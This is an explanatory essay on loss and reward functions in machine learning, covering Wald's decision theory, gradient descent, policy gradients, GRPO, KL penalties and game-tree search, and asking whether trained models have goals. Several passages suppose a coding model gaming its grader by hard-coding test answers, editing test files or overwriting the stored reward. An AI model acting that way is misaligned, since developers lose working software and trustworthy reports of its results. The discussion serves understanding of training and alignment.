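# Loss functions, reward functions and whether machines trained on them have goals

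## What do loss, reward and goal mean?

A loss function scores an output or a prediction, and lower scores are better. A reward function scores a situation, an action or a finished piece of work, and higher scores are better. Both are used in machine learning, in which programs get their behaviour from training rather than hand-written instructions. Engineers let a system produce something, calculate the score, and change the system slightly so that its scores improve. After many such changes, the system may play chess, label photographs or write software.

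People often call a system's loss or reward function its goal. They say, for example, that a chess program's goal is to win or that a chatbot's goal is to predict the next word. This shorthand does little harm, but taken literally it is a claim about what the system is trying to achieve, and a scoring rule alone does not settle that. The word "loss" came into machine learning from statistics, where it did describe somebody's aims.

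### Loss as the chooser's own standard

Campolo (2025), in *Loss*, a history of the idea of error, finds the statistical sense of the word in a 1939 paper by the mathematician Abraham Wald. Wald had industrial production in mind, where one can "express the importance of an error in terms of money". According to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, the paper treated the two main problems of statistics at the time, testing hypotheses and estimating quantities, as cases of a single problem, how to make a decision when the facts are uncertain.

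Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, used the example of a buyer who must accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods. The buyer does not know the fraction $p$ of defective units. Below some break-even fraction $p_0$ the buyer would rather accept, and above it the buyer would rather reject. A wrong decision costs more the further $p$ lies from $p_0$:

$$\text{loss of accepting} = c_1(p - p_0) \ \text{ if } p > p_0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

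$$\text{loss of rejecting} = c_2(p_0 - p) \ \text{ if } p \le p_0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Suppose, for example, that $p_0$ is 5%, $c_1$ is \$200,000 and $c_2$ is \$100,000. Based on past deliveries, the buyer thinks there is a 70% chance that 2% of the lot is defective and a 30% chance that 10% is. Accepting the lot loses nothing in the first case and \$10,000 in the second, so the expected loss is \$3,000. Rejecting it loses \$3,000 in the first case and nothing in the second, so the expected loss is \$2,100. The buyer should therefore reject the lot, even though it is probably good.

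Wald's full theory lets the buyer pay to inspect a sample first. The buyer chooses a rule for turning samples into decisions, and Wald defined the rule's risk as its expected loss plus the expected cost of inspection. A buyer with prior probabilities, like the one above, takes the rule with the lowest average risk. Wald suggested that a buyer without them take the rule whose worst possible risk is smallest. Robbins (1951), in a review of *Statistical decision functions*, doubted that statisticians would care much for this second criterion, because it treats nature as an opponent, and most people have at least a vague idea of what is likely.

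In statistical decision theory, the loss function expresses the preferences of the person making the decision. Wald introduced it to express the "degree of preference" among decisions. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, restates the theory in terms of maximising welfare, and describes the welfare function as a formal statement of what the planner wants to achieve. He adds that Wald apparently never addressed how a planner should write one down. The economist Ragnar Frisch later proposed asking politicians to choose between hypothetical policies and working out the function from their answers. That procedure makes sense only if the politicians have preferences before anyone writes the function.

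The buyer also uses the loss function when choosing. If the cost of rejecting good lots doubles, the expected loss from rejecting becomes \$4,200, and the buyer accepts even though their beliefs haven't changed.

### Loss as a signal for adjustment

Machine learning researchers still use the word "loss", but for a different purpose. As Campolo describes training, the loss measures the difference between a model's output and the output its makers wanted, and this measurement guides changes to the model.

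LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in their survey *Deep learning*, explain the procedure with a network that sorts images into categories. The network takes in an image and puts out a score for each category. A function measures how far those scores are from the desired ones. Inside the network are its parameters, also called weights: adjustable numbers, which the survey compares to knobs, that fix what output follows from what input. A typical system of 2015 might have hundreds of millions of them. For every parameter, the learning algorithm calculates how much the error would rise or fall if that parameter went up by a tiny amount. The list of these answers is the gradient. Gradient descent means moving each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then doing the same with more examples, over and over. (How the calculation works is a matter for the next section.)

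During training, a separate piece of software calculates the error and adjusts the network's parameters. The network turns images into scores, and it need not contain any representation of the error. The survey's sentence "The machine then modifies its internal adjustable parameters to reduce this error" can give a quick reader the mistaken impression that the network examines its mistakes and has a goal of doing better.

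The classifier can be compared with the buyer. Once training ends, engineers normally fix the parameters, and the classifier labels new photographs without anyone computing a loss. If someone then changed the loss function, every label would stay the same until somebody trained the network again. The loss function explains how the classifier came to have its parameters. The claim that it also describes something the classifier is trying to do needs a separate argument, which few people would make for an image classifier.

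### Reward, return and policy

The argument is more tempting when a system acts. A coding model, for example, is a network that can edit files and run programs as well as produce text. A developer asks one for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and has written five tests, each with a list and the expected answer.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries outputs, and training makes those that score well more likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes this as a loop between an agent and an environment. The agent receives an observation, which for the coding model is the request, the files and any error messages. Its policy, the rule that turns observations into probabilities over actions, picks an action, such as editing a line or running the program. The coding model's policy is the network with its current parameters. The environment then returns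 a new observation and sometimes a reward, and the loop repeats. Suppose the reward is 0 at every step until the model hands in its work, and then 1 if all five tests pass.

Because rewards arrive over time, RL needs a way to add them up. The return from time $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ below 1, later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the only reward, of 1, comes at the end. Reaching it in 15 steps is worth $0.99^{15}$, or about 0.86, and reaching it in 17 steps about 0.84, so training with this return slightly favours the quicker route. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and the many edits that lead up to a working program would earn no credit at all. When a model writes a single answer and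 gets a single score, there is nothing to add up and the return is just that score.

A value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a situation, or from taking a given action in it, if the agent keeps following its current policy. For the coding model, a half-finished program with one small bug has a higher value than an empty file, though neither has earned any reward yet.

Murphy gives different accounts of where the reward comes from. Near the start, the agent uses the reward function to measure the value of its actions, and a diagram shows the agent working out rewards by comparing its state with an internal goal. A few pages later, the environment sends the reward. Later still, the user defines the reward function to encourage some desired behaviour. The mathematics is the same in each case, but the difference matters a great deal for the question of goals, because only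 the first account resembles Wald's buyer. In the coding case, the developer wrote the tests and a program outside the network runs them. It is a separate question whether a number per step could express everything a developer might want.

### How a current language model is made

Language models go through both kinds of training, first with a loss and then with a reward.

In the first stage, pretraining, the network goes through an enormous amount of text and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If it gave probability $p$ to the token that really came next, the loss is $-\ln p$. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Gradient descent lowers the average loss. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this objective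 a powerful but far from perfect proxy for a model that responds sensibly to any prompt. A model that predicts code well has learned a lot about medians, but it has also learned what buggy code looks like and may well continue a buggy file with more bugs.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, usually after some further training on examples of good answers. The developers need a grader, which is anything that scores the model's outputs. No rule can check the answers to open-ended requests, so the developers ask people which of two responses is better and train another network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. *RRC* (2026), for example, trained its reward models on about 40,500 labelled preference examples. The reward model then scores the language model's answers instead of people.

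Where a program can check the answer, developers can do without the reward model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a final RL stage that uses only such tasks, and explains that a reward model's errors could otherwise dominate the training signal. The rule for a checked reward can be very simple. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools can prove that a program meets its specification. A program earned 1.0 if it built, verified and passed a set of anti-cheating checks, 0.1 if it built and passed those checks but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. Wald had already allowed a similar scheme for cases where nobody can put a figure on a loss, with 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one. The anti-cheating checks suggest that the developers expected some programs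 to satisfy the verifier without doing the task.

Developers can also mix graders. In some runs of *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a verifier scored answers to questions with known solutions while a reward model scored conversation, and the researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale. A sum like that is an engineering decision about how strongly each kind of feedback should change the parameters, and it is hard to read as one coherent wish of the model's.

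Improvements increasingly come from this second stage, which refines models after their initial training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

### Three things called "the goal"

Someone who asks about the trained coding model's goal could mean the developers' aim, which is working software. They could mean the training score, which measures whether the tests pass. Or they could mean whatever the model itself steers towards, in the sense that it would change its actions to get there if circumstances changed.

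The training score differs from the developers' aim because the tests are only a sample of the possible inputs. A program that contains only a table of the five test lists and their medians passes every test but cannot find the median of a sixth list. A buyer who inspects ten units from a lot of a thousand takes the same sort of risk, except that training changes the model in response to the tests, while inspection leaves the lot unchanged.

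The distinction between score and model is harder to see. CSET separates the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system does. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind have a similar scheme, which Analytics India Magazine reports as wishes, blueprint and behaviour. Both schemes end with behaviour, which can be observed, but the same behaviour can come from different aims. A model that has passed thousands of tests may be trying to write working programs, or trying to pass tests. It may also have no particular aim and simply write the kind of code that earned reward before.

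An unusual case can help tell these apart. For example, one of the five tests might wrongly expect the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to be 2 instead of 2.5. A model that steers towards passing tests adds a special case for that list. A model that steers towards working software writes a correct function, fails the test and perhaps reports the mistake. A model with only good coding habits also writes a correct function and fails the test, so this case doesn't distinguish it from the second model. One would have to see what each does next, when the ordinary method stops working.

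### Four uses of "loss"

The word "loss" has at least four uses in writing about AI, and "reward" has the same four.

"Reward" can mean a physical event or a mathematical object. The event happens during training, when a computer tests a program the model wrote to compute a median, stores a 1 if it passes or a 0 if it fails, and changes the model's parameters accordingly. The mathematical object is the function that assigns 1 to every program that would pass the tests and 0 to every program that would not. Theorems about learning are about this function, which is defined whether or not a computer ever evaluates it.

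Saying that a loss function "represents" a goal or is "aligned with" it can also mean several things. Suppose a developer says that a reward function is perfectly aligned with writing good software. This might mean that only good programs can earn the reward, that good programs do best in some idealised version of the learning problem, or that training with this reward will in fact produce a model that writes good software. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a reward based on five simple tests doesn't satisfy the first, because a program can pass by looking up the answers in a table. Yet training on thousands of problems with tests just as simple might still produce a model that writes decent software, if the model happens to find honest solutions first.

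Finally, people speak of a system that wants low loss or high reward. Even if a system did want something like this, the phrase could mean several things. The system might want to pass tests, in which case editing the test file would work as well as fixing the program. It might want a high number in the memory location where the training computer stores the score, in which case it would do better to overwrite the number and leave the tests alone. Or it might want the training procedure to keep it in its present form, and care about the score only as a means to that. These preferences would lead to different actions, so a safeguard against one might not work against the others.

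The usual mistake is to confuse one use of these words with another. Training is a physical process that reduces the loss, but it doesn't follow that the model wants to reduce its loss, just as it didn't follow for the image classifier. Some models may turn out to want this, but we would need evidence about those models to show it.

Some alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, want to stop saying that a loss function represents a goal. They would have developers describe how the model should think and act, then explain why this loss, in this training set-up, should produce such a model. Others find the older way of talking useful. Training tends to remove behaviour that scores badly, so they think it is worth asking whether any given bad behaviour would score badly. That is a useful question, and answering it doesn't require a theory of the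 model's motives. For example, we can check the table of five answers against the five tests and find that it passes.

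## How does a score change a model during training?

During training, a score leads to a small change in each of a network's parameters. Suppose a model is asked for the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and has only three possible answers. It assigns a probability of 0.2 to the correct answer, 2.5, and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 to the wrong answers, 2 and 3. Real models write their answers one token at a time, from a vocabulary of many thousands, but the arithmetic is the same.

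### Learning from a known answer

The network doesn't produce these probabilities directly. Its last layer produces one number for each answer, which can be positive or negative and of any size. These numbers are the logits, and a formula known as the softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of answer $i$. Logits of 0, 0.92 and 0.41, for example, give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Only the differences between logits matter, so 10, 10.92 and 10.41 would give the same probabilities.

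When developers know the right answer, they can train the model on it with the same loss as in pretraining, $-\ln p$, which researchers call cross-entropy. Here it is $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61. Putting the softmax into this gives

$$L = -\ln p_1 = -z_1 + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The slope of $L$ for each logit is then just the answer's probability, minus 1 if the answer is the correct one:

$$\nabla_z L = (0.2 - 1,\ 0.5,\ 0.3) = (-0.8,\ 0.5,\ 0.3)$$

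Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so a step of size 1 adds 0.8 to the first logit and subtracts 0.5 and 0.3 from the other two. The probabilities become 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, and the loss falls to 0.78.

Engineers can't set the logits directly, because the logits depend on the parameters. Suppose that a small increase in a parameter $w$ raises the first logit by twice as much, raises the second by the same amount, and doesn't change the third. The slope of the loss for $w$ is then $-0.8 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1 = -1.1$, so $w$ should go up. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates this slope for every parameter. It works back from the logits one layer at a time, so it can reuse the results from each layer in the layer before it.

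Step sizes in practice are also much smaller than 1. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used a step size of one millionth in the RL stage of training a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. A model uses the same parameters to answer every question, so a large step that corrected its answer about the median of four numbers might spoil many other answers.

### Learning from a score

Now suppose nobody shows the model the right answer. Instead, a checker returns 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training adjusts the model to increase the expected reward, $J = \sum_y p(y)\, r(y)$, where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. In the example, $J$ is 0.2.

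The checker's verdict on a given answer doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so a change in the parameters affects $J$ only through the probabilities:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla p(y)$$

With three answers, a computer could work this out directly. It could not do so for a page of code, because there are far too many possible pages. As Murphy explains, the way round this is a fact about logarithms, $\nabla \ln p = \nabla p / p$. Replacing $\nabla p(y)$ with $p(y)\, \nabla \ln p(y)$ gives

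$$\nabla J = \sum_y p(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla \ln p(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla \ln p(y)\, \big]$$

This is the policy gradient. The right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers, so engineers can estimate it by sampling a few answers and scoring them. The reward multiplies $\nabla \ln p(y)$, which is the change that makes $y$ more likely. Supervised training would make the same change if $y$ were the known answer.

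If the model answers 2.5, the reward is 1 and the logits change by (0.8, −0.5, −0.3), as before. If it answers 2 or 3, the reward is 0 and the logits don't change. The model answers 2.5 a fifth of the time, so the average change is (0.16, −0.10, −0.06), which is the supervised update scaled by 0.2. A step of size 1 using this average change raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.46 when the developers supply the answer.

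The formula doesn't require the slope of the reward, so the grader can be a program that runs tests or a person who presses a button. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers use RL on tasks graded this way because the grader scores an answer only after the model has sampled it, and one cannot differentiate through the sampling.

The logarithm of a longer response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so the reward multiplies every token's term by the same amount. If a coding model writes a working program with one pointless line, the update makes that line more likely too. Over many samples this effect tends to cancel out, because the line also appears in failed programs, but it makes learning slow.

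In the example, the supervised update is just the average RL update multiplied by $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this in *Diversity or Precision?* to describe pretraining as a kind of RL in which each token is a complete task, with a reward of $1/p$ for the token that really came next and 0 for every other token. In the example the reward would be 5, which turns the average RL update of 0.16 into the supervised update of 0.8. The wrong tokens get no penalty, and become less likely only because the probabilities have to add up to 1. *GFT* (2026) treats training on whole demonstrations similarly, with a reward of 1 for an exact match and the same $1/p$ as a weight.

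Wu and colleagues also changed this implied reward and pretrained models on the result. One version gave extra reward for the correct token (about 5.5 instead of 5 at a probability of 0.2). The models predicted text about as well as before, but their predictions were more concentrated, and they did better in later RL on mathematics.

It is therefore hard to argue from the formulas alone that RL gives a model a goal and next-token prediction does not. The two still differ in where the outputs come from. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the gradient of supervised training, which averages over expert demonstrations, with that of RL, which averages over the model's own responses. RL can therefore reinforce a method that no expert demonstrated, including one that nobody wanted.

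### Only relative scores matter

Suppose the checker gives 11 for a right answer and 10 for a wrong one. One might expect wrong answers to become more likely, since each now earns 10. On average they don't. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds this to the gradient:

$$c \sum_y p(y)\, \nabla \ln p(y) = c \sum_y \nabla p(y) = c\, \nabla \sum_y p(y) = c\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the extra term is zero. The average update is still (0.16, −0.10, −0.06).

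A single sample can still push the model toward a wrong answer. If the model answers 2 and gets 10 for it, the update adds 5 to that answer's logit, and only a large number of other samples will cancel this out. Engineers therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the reward the model can expect on that question. The result is the advantage, or how much better or worse the response did than expected. By the argument above, the baseline can be any number that doesn't depend on which response the model gave.

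The argument applies when each response gets a single score. If a grader instead added a positive constant at every step of a task, longer attempts would get a larger total bonus, and training would make the model more likely to take unnecessary steps.

Developers used to get the baseline from a second network, about as large as the model itself, which they trained to estimate the value function. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the group provides its own baseline:

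$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the right answer was answer 1, and the model gave answer 2 twice and answer 3 once, the average change in the logits for answers 1, 2 and 3 is (0.43, −0.29, −0.14). A step of size 1 then raises the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.33. Rewards of 101, 100, 100 and 100 would have the same effect, and so would 10, 0, 0 and 0.

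If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the parameters. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. A model with full marks on every question would get no update, so a reward in this method is not like a payment that accumulates.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect. On a very easy or very hard question, nearly all the rewards are the same, so the standard deviation is small and the few exceptions get large advantages. Murphy reports that this can make training unstable, and that a variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* works out how much each method weights a question, given the model's chance $p$ of getting it right:

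| Chance of a right answer | Plain RL: 1 | GRPO: $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | Cross-entropy: $1/p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10 | 1.01 |

The researchers trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a reward of 1 for the right category and 0 otherwise. An untrained classifier is almost never right, and plain RL made no real progress even with a great many samples per image, while cross-entropy improved steadily. They then changed the RL method slightly, dividing the sum of the updates by the number of successes instead of the number of samples. With one success in four samples, this gives the full supervised update of (0.8, −0.5, −0.3). Given enough samples, the changed method closely tracked cross-entropy, even though the reward function was the same.

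The weighting also affects what a model can learn from RL. In *DeepSeekMath*, RL raised the model's score on a test of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. When the model answered each question many times, the majority answer was right more often than before RL, but the chance that at least one answer was right had not improved. The researchers concluded that RL had mostly made the model more consistent in giving answers it could already produce. This makes sense, since the update can only strengthen a response that the model has sampled. But RL can also raise the chance of at least one right answer. The modified method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, which gives more weight to hard questions, did so in seven of eight comparisons with the original models.

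GRPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the model, a limit taken from an older algorithm, PPO. Once a rewarded token has become, say, 20% more likely than it was when the model produced it, that token's term stops contributing to the update. In the example, the probability of the correct answer could rise from 0.20 to 0.24 before the developers had to collect new samples. Some later versions allow increases of 28%, because a tight limit holds back rare tokens the most.

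### Where the scores come from

The checker in the example compares an answer with a key, and much of the 2025 and 2026 work on mathematics and code relies on automatic checks like this. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses correctness as the only reward in its mathematics stage. It leaves out the extra reward some developers give for tidy formatting, because this can make a model less likely to try new approaches. The check usually covers only the final answer, so a model that reasons badly but writes the correct answer, 2.5, gets the same score of 1 as a model that reasons well. The update then makes the bad reasoning more likely along with the answer.

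The update follows the answer key even when the key is wrong. If the key mistakenly lists 2 as the median, the average change becomes (−0.10, 0.25, −0.15), and the model learns the mistake faster than it would have learned the correct answer, because it already gave 2 the highest probability. *DeepSeekMath* notes that current algorithms rely completely on the reward, and reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a well-known dataset of graded mathematical solutions, even though trained annotators labelled it carefully.

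Many requests have no key, and for these developers can use a reward model. To predict people's choices, they usually assume a formula by Bradley and Terry from 1952, which *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) still takes as its starting point. The reward model gives each response a score, and the chance that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ depends on the difference:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

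Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the person prefers $a$, a lead of 1 for $a$ means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. The reward model learns by cross-entropy, like the classifier. Suppose it scores $a$ at 0.3 and $b$ at 0.8, and the person prefers $a$. The formula gives that choice a probability of 0.38, so the loss is 0.97. The gradient then pushes $a$'s score up and $b$'s down. So the reward for one network is the output of another network that developers trained with a loss.

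The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. A reward model that added 10 to every score would predict people's choices equally well. This does no harm, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the expected policy gradient either.

The formula also assumes that people's choices reflect a single true reward and depart from it only by chance. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) doubt this in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They cite two prominent projects in which pairs of annotators agreed on the better response only 68% and 72% of the time. Some of the disagreement is surely due to carelessness, but some must arise because people want different things, and a reward model averages over their preferences.

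A language model can take the annotators' place. Murphy describes systems in which one model compares or scores another's responses, sometimes following a written list of principles or writing out its reasons before it gives a number. A rubric makes the instructions more specific. Suppose someone asks about a cough that won't go away. The rubric might give 3 points for asking how long it has lasted and 5 for listing the signs that call for a doctor, and take away 4 for recommending antibiotics outright. A language model decides which items apply, and a program adds up the points and divides by 8, the maximum. A response that does all three things gets 0.5. Rubrics let developers use RL where no simple check exists, but anything the rubric leaves out has no effect on the score, and the model that applies it can make mistakes or give higher scores to flattering responses.

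The update doesn't depend on where the score came from. A score of 0.5 multiplies the gradient in the same way whether it came from a rubric or a reward model.

### A penalty for drifting

A model that trains for long enough against an imperfect grader may find odd responses that score well. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out the standard recipe, which is to fit a reward model to people's preferences and then maximise

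$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the model in training. The KL divergence is zero when the two give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$.

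This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Putting $\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into $\beta \ln Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

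With $\beta = 1$, the correct answer's old probability of 0.2 is multiplied by $e$, about 2.72, and the other two probabilities stay the same. After rescaling, the three probabilities are 0.40, 0.37 and 0.22. With $\beta = 0.25$, the multiplier is $e^4$, about 55, and the correct answer's probability becomes 0.93. In both cases the wrong answers keep their old ratio of five to three because they received the same reward.

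So the best model under this objective is often wrong. At $\beta = 1$, a model that always answered 2.5 would get a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.61, for a total of −0.61. The starting model, which is right a fifth of the time, has a total of 0.2, and the best model has about 0.30.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs given new evidence. The starting model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ measures how strongly the reward supports each response, and the trained model is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds on 2.5 are 1 to 4. At $\beta = 1$, the evidence from the reward multiplies these odds by 2.72, giving 2.72 to 4, or a probability of 0.40.

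Korbak and colleagues think this is a better description than reward maximisation. Suppose the three responses are jokes that score 1, 0.9 and 0.9. Without the penalty, the optimum is to tell the first joke every time, which is undesirable even if that joke is the best and the reward model is flawless. With the penalty at $\beta = 1$, the probabilities change only slightly, to 0.22, 0.49 and 0.29. Korbak and colleagues also point to methods that work about as well by bringing a model close to a target distribution without maximising a reward. They conclude that the usual recipe succeeds because it, too, brings the model close to a target.

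The Bayesian description is literally true only in a case Murphy mentions, where the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a response is acceptable and $\beta$ is 1. The trained model then gives each response the probability that the starting model would give it if the response were already known to be acceptable. With other rewards, the description is more of an analogy. For example, a reliable checker ought to rule out the answer 2 altogether, but at $\beta = 1$ it only makes 2 somewhat less likely.

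It is also unclear how well the result describes real training. The formula gives the end point, and developers usually stop well before it. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ at 0.04. If its rewards had been 0 and 1, the optimum in the example would have given the wrong answers a probability of less than one in a billion. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has drifted a certain distance. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not yet explain how reward grows with drift in experiments.

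Many developers have since dropped the penalty for tasks with automatic checks. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* both leave it out so that the model can explore more widely. Their models still improved, which counts against the claim that RL without the penalty leads to collapse, although a mathematics question has one right answer and doesn't need the variety that jokes do. Some narrowing still occurs. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* found that GRPO pushed the model towards getting each question either always right or always wrong.

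Finally, the formula can run backwards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) solves it for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \text{constant}$$

In the example at $\beta = 1$, the logarithms are 0.70 for the correct answer and −0.30 for each wrong one, and their difference of 1 equals the difference between the rewards. Developers can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on people's choices, without a reward model. By the same reasoning, almost any change in a model's probabilities is the best possible response to some reward with some penalty. Being able to describe a trained model as optimal for a reward is therefore poor evidence that the model is trying to get that reward.

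### The reward as a coefficient

*DeepSeekMath* writes all these methods in a common form. Each method takes some outputs, finds the parameter change that would make each output more likely, and multiplies that change by a number called the gradient coefficient. In supervised training on demonstrations, the coefficient is always 1. In RL, the algorithm calculates it from the reward, so whether a score of 0 is a punishment depends on the algorithm. When the checker scores a wrong answer 0, plain RL uses a coefficient of 0 and doesn't change the parameters, while GRPO, in the group of four above, uses −0.58 and makes the answer less likely.

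The training procedure scores the coding model's response after the model has finished writing it. The training software then subtracts the baseline from the score of 1 and multiplies the gradient by the result. The tokens the model received did not include the score, and the model didn't need to represent it to write the program. When the model next gets a similar request, its parameters are slightly different, but it has no record of the scoring unless someone adds one.

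The mathematics of the update neither requires a model to represent reward nor prevents it from doing so. Some RL systems use one network both to choose actions and to estimate value, as Murphy describes, so part of the network predicts the return. Developers can also feed a grader's written comments back to a model as text. A coding model can often open the test file, and a language model's training data includes a good deal about how developers train language models. If predicting the grader's verdict helps a model produce responses that score well, training may strengthen the computation that makes the prediction. A later section examines the alignment researcher Alex Turner's argument about what models come to value, which starts from the coefficient view.

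The reward function affects the parameters only through the scores it gives to outputs the model produced. Suppose two training runs start from the same model and use the same random numbers. In one, a program compares the final answer with a key. In the other, a mathematician reads the whole solution and approves it only if the reasoning is sound. If the two graders agree on every response that comes up, every update is the same and the runs produce identical models. The developers might still describe the runs differently, saying that the first rewarded matching the key and the second rewarded sound reasoning.

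## When does a system score its own options before it acts?

A grader usually has no role once training ends, but some systems also calculate scores while they run. They generate several options, score each one and act on the one with the best score. Such a system is more like Wald's buyer than the image classifier is, because changing the scores changes its next choice without retraining.

A policy network also attaches a number to each option, but that number is the probability of choosing the option, not an estimate of how well it would turn out. In the median example, the model gives the answer 2 with probability 0.5 and the correct answer, 2.5, with probability 0.2. LeCun (2022), in slides for a talk, separates two modes of action along these lines. In Mode 1, a policy turns the current situation directly into an action. In Mode 2, the system proposes a sequence of actions, predicts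 the result and adjusts the sequence to improve it. Some RL systems fall in between. They estimate the return from each available action and take the action with the highest estimate, but they don't predict what would happen next.

### Search in board games

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its network has two outputs, or heads. Given a position, the policy head assigns a probability to each legal move, and the value head estimates the result of the game.

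A separate search program uses both heads. It starts from the current position and follows one possible line of play until it reaches a position it hasn't seen before. The value head evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move that led there. Then it starts again from the top. At each step along the way, it follows the move $a$ with the highest

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

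where $Q(a)$ is the average value found so far after that move, $P(a)$ is the policy head's probability, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, $N$ is the total for all moves in that position, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours moves that the policy head rates as likely, and shrinks as the search tries them.

Suppose a position has only two legal moves, a quiet move and a sacrifice. The policy head gives the quiet move 0.9 and the sacrifice 0.1. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the quiet move leads to positions worth 0.1 and the sacrifice to positions worth 0.6. With $c$ at 1.5 and untried moves counted as 0, the search tries the quiet move 11 times before it first tries the sacrifice. It then finds the sacrifice's higher value, and after 100 tries, about three quarters have been of the sacrifice. The program plays the move it has tried most,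 so it plays the sacrifice, although the policy head alone would have favoured the quiet move.

The search also affects training. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes this in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same design. Its developers train the policy head to match the share of tries the search gave each move, and the value head to match the game's final result. The policy head therefore learns to predict what the search would choose.

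AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to compute which position follows each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced its successor, MuZero, which learns a substitute for the rules. MuZero's network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers and predicts how that list would change after each action, along with the reward and the value. The search uses these predictions. Murphy calls this kind of search decision-time planning and contrasts it with background planning, in which a model of the environment is used only to train a policy.

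In these programs, the estimated result helps to choose the move. If an engineer reversed the sign of every value, then with enough search the engine would start playing to lose, even though its parameters hadn't changed.

### Planning with a model of the world

Robots can plan in a similar way. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it how a scene changes when a robot arm moves. To make the arm pick up an object and put it somewhere, a planner was given a picture of the desired result. It tried out movements inside the model and selected those whose predicted result came closest to the picture. This worked on arms in two labs without further training. Because the planner scores movements against the picture, a new picture would immediately lead to different movements.

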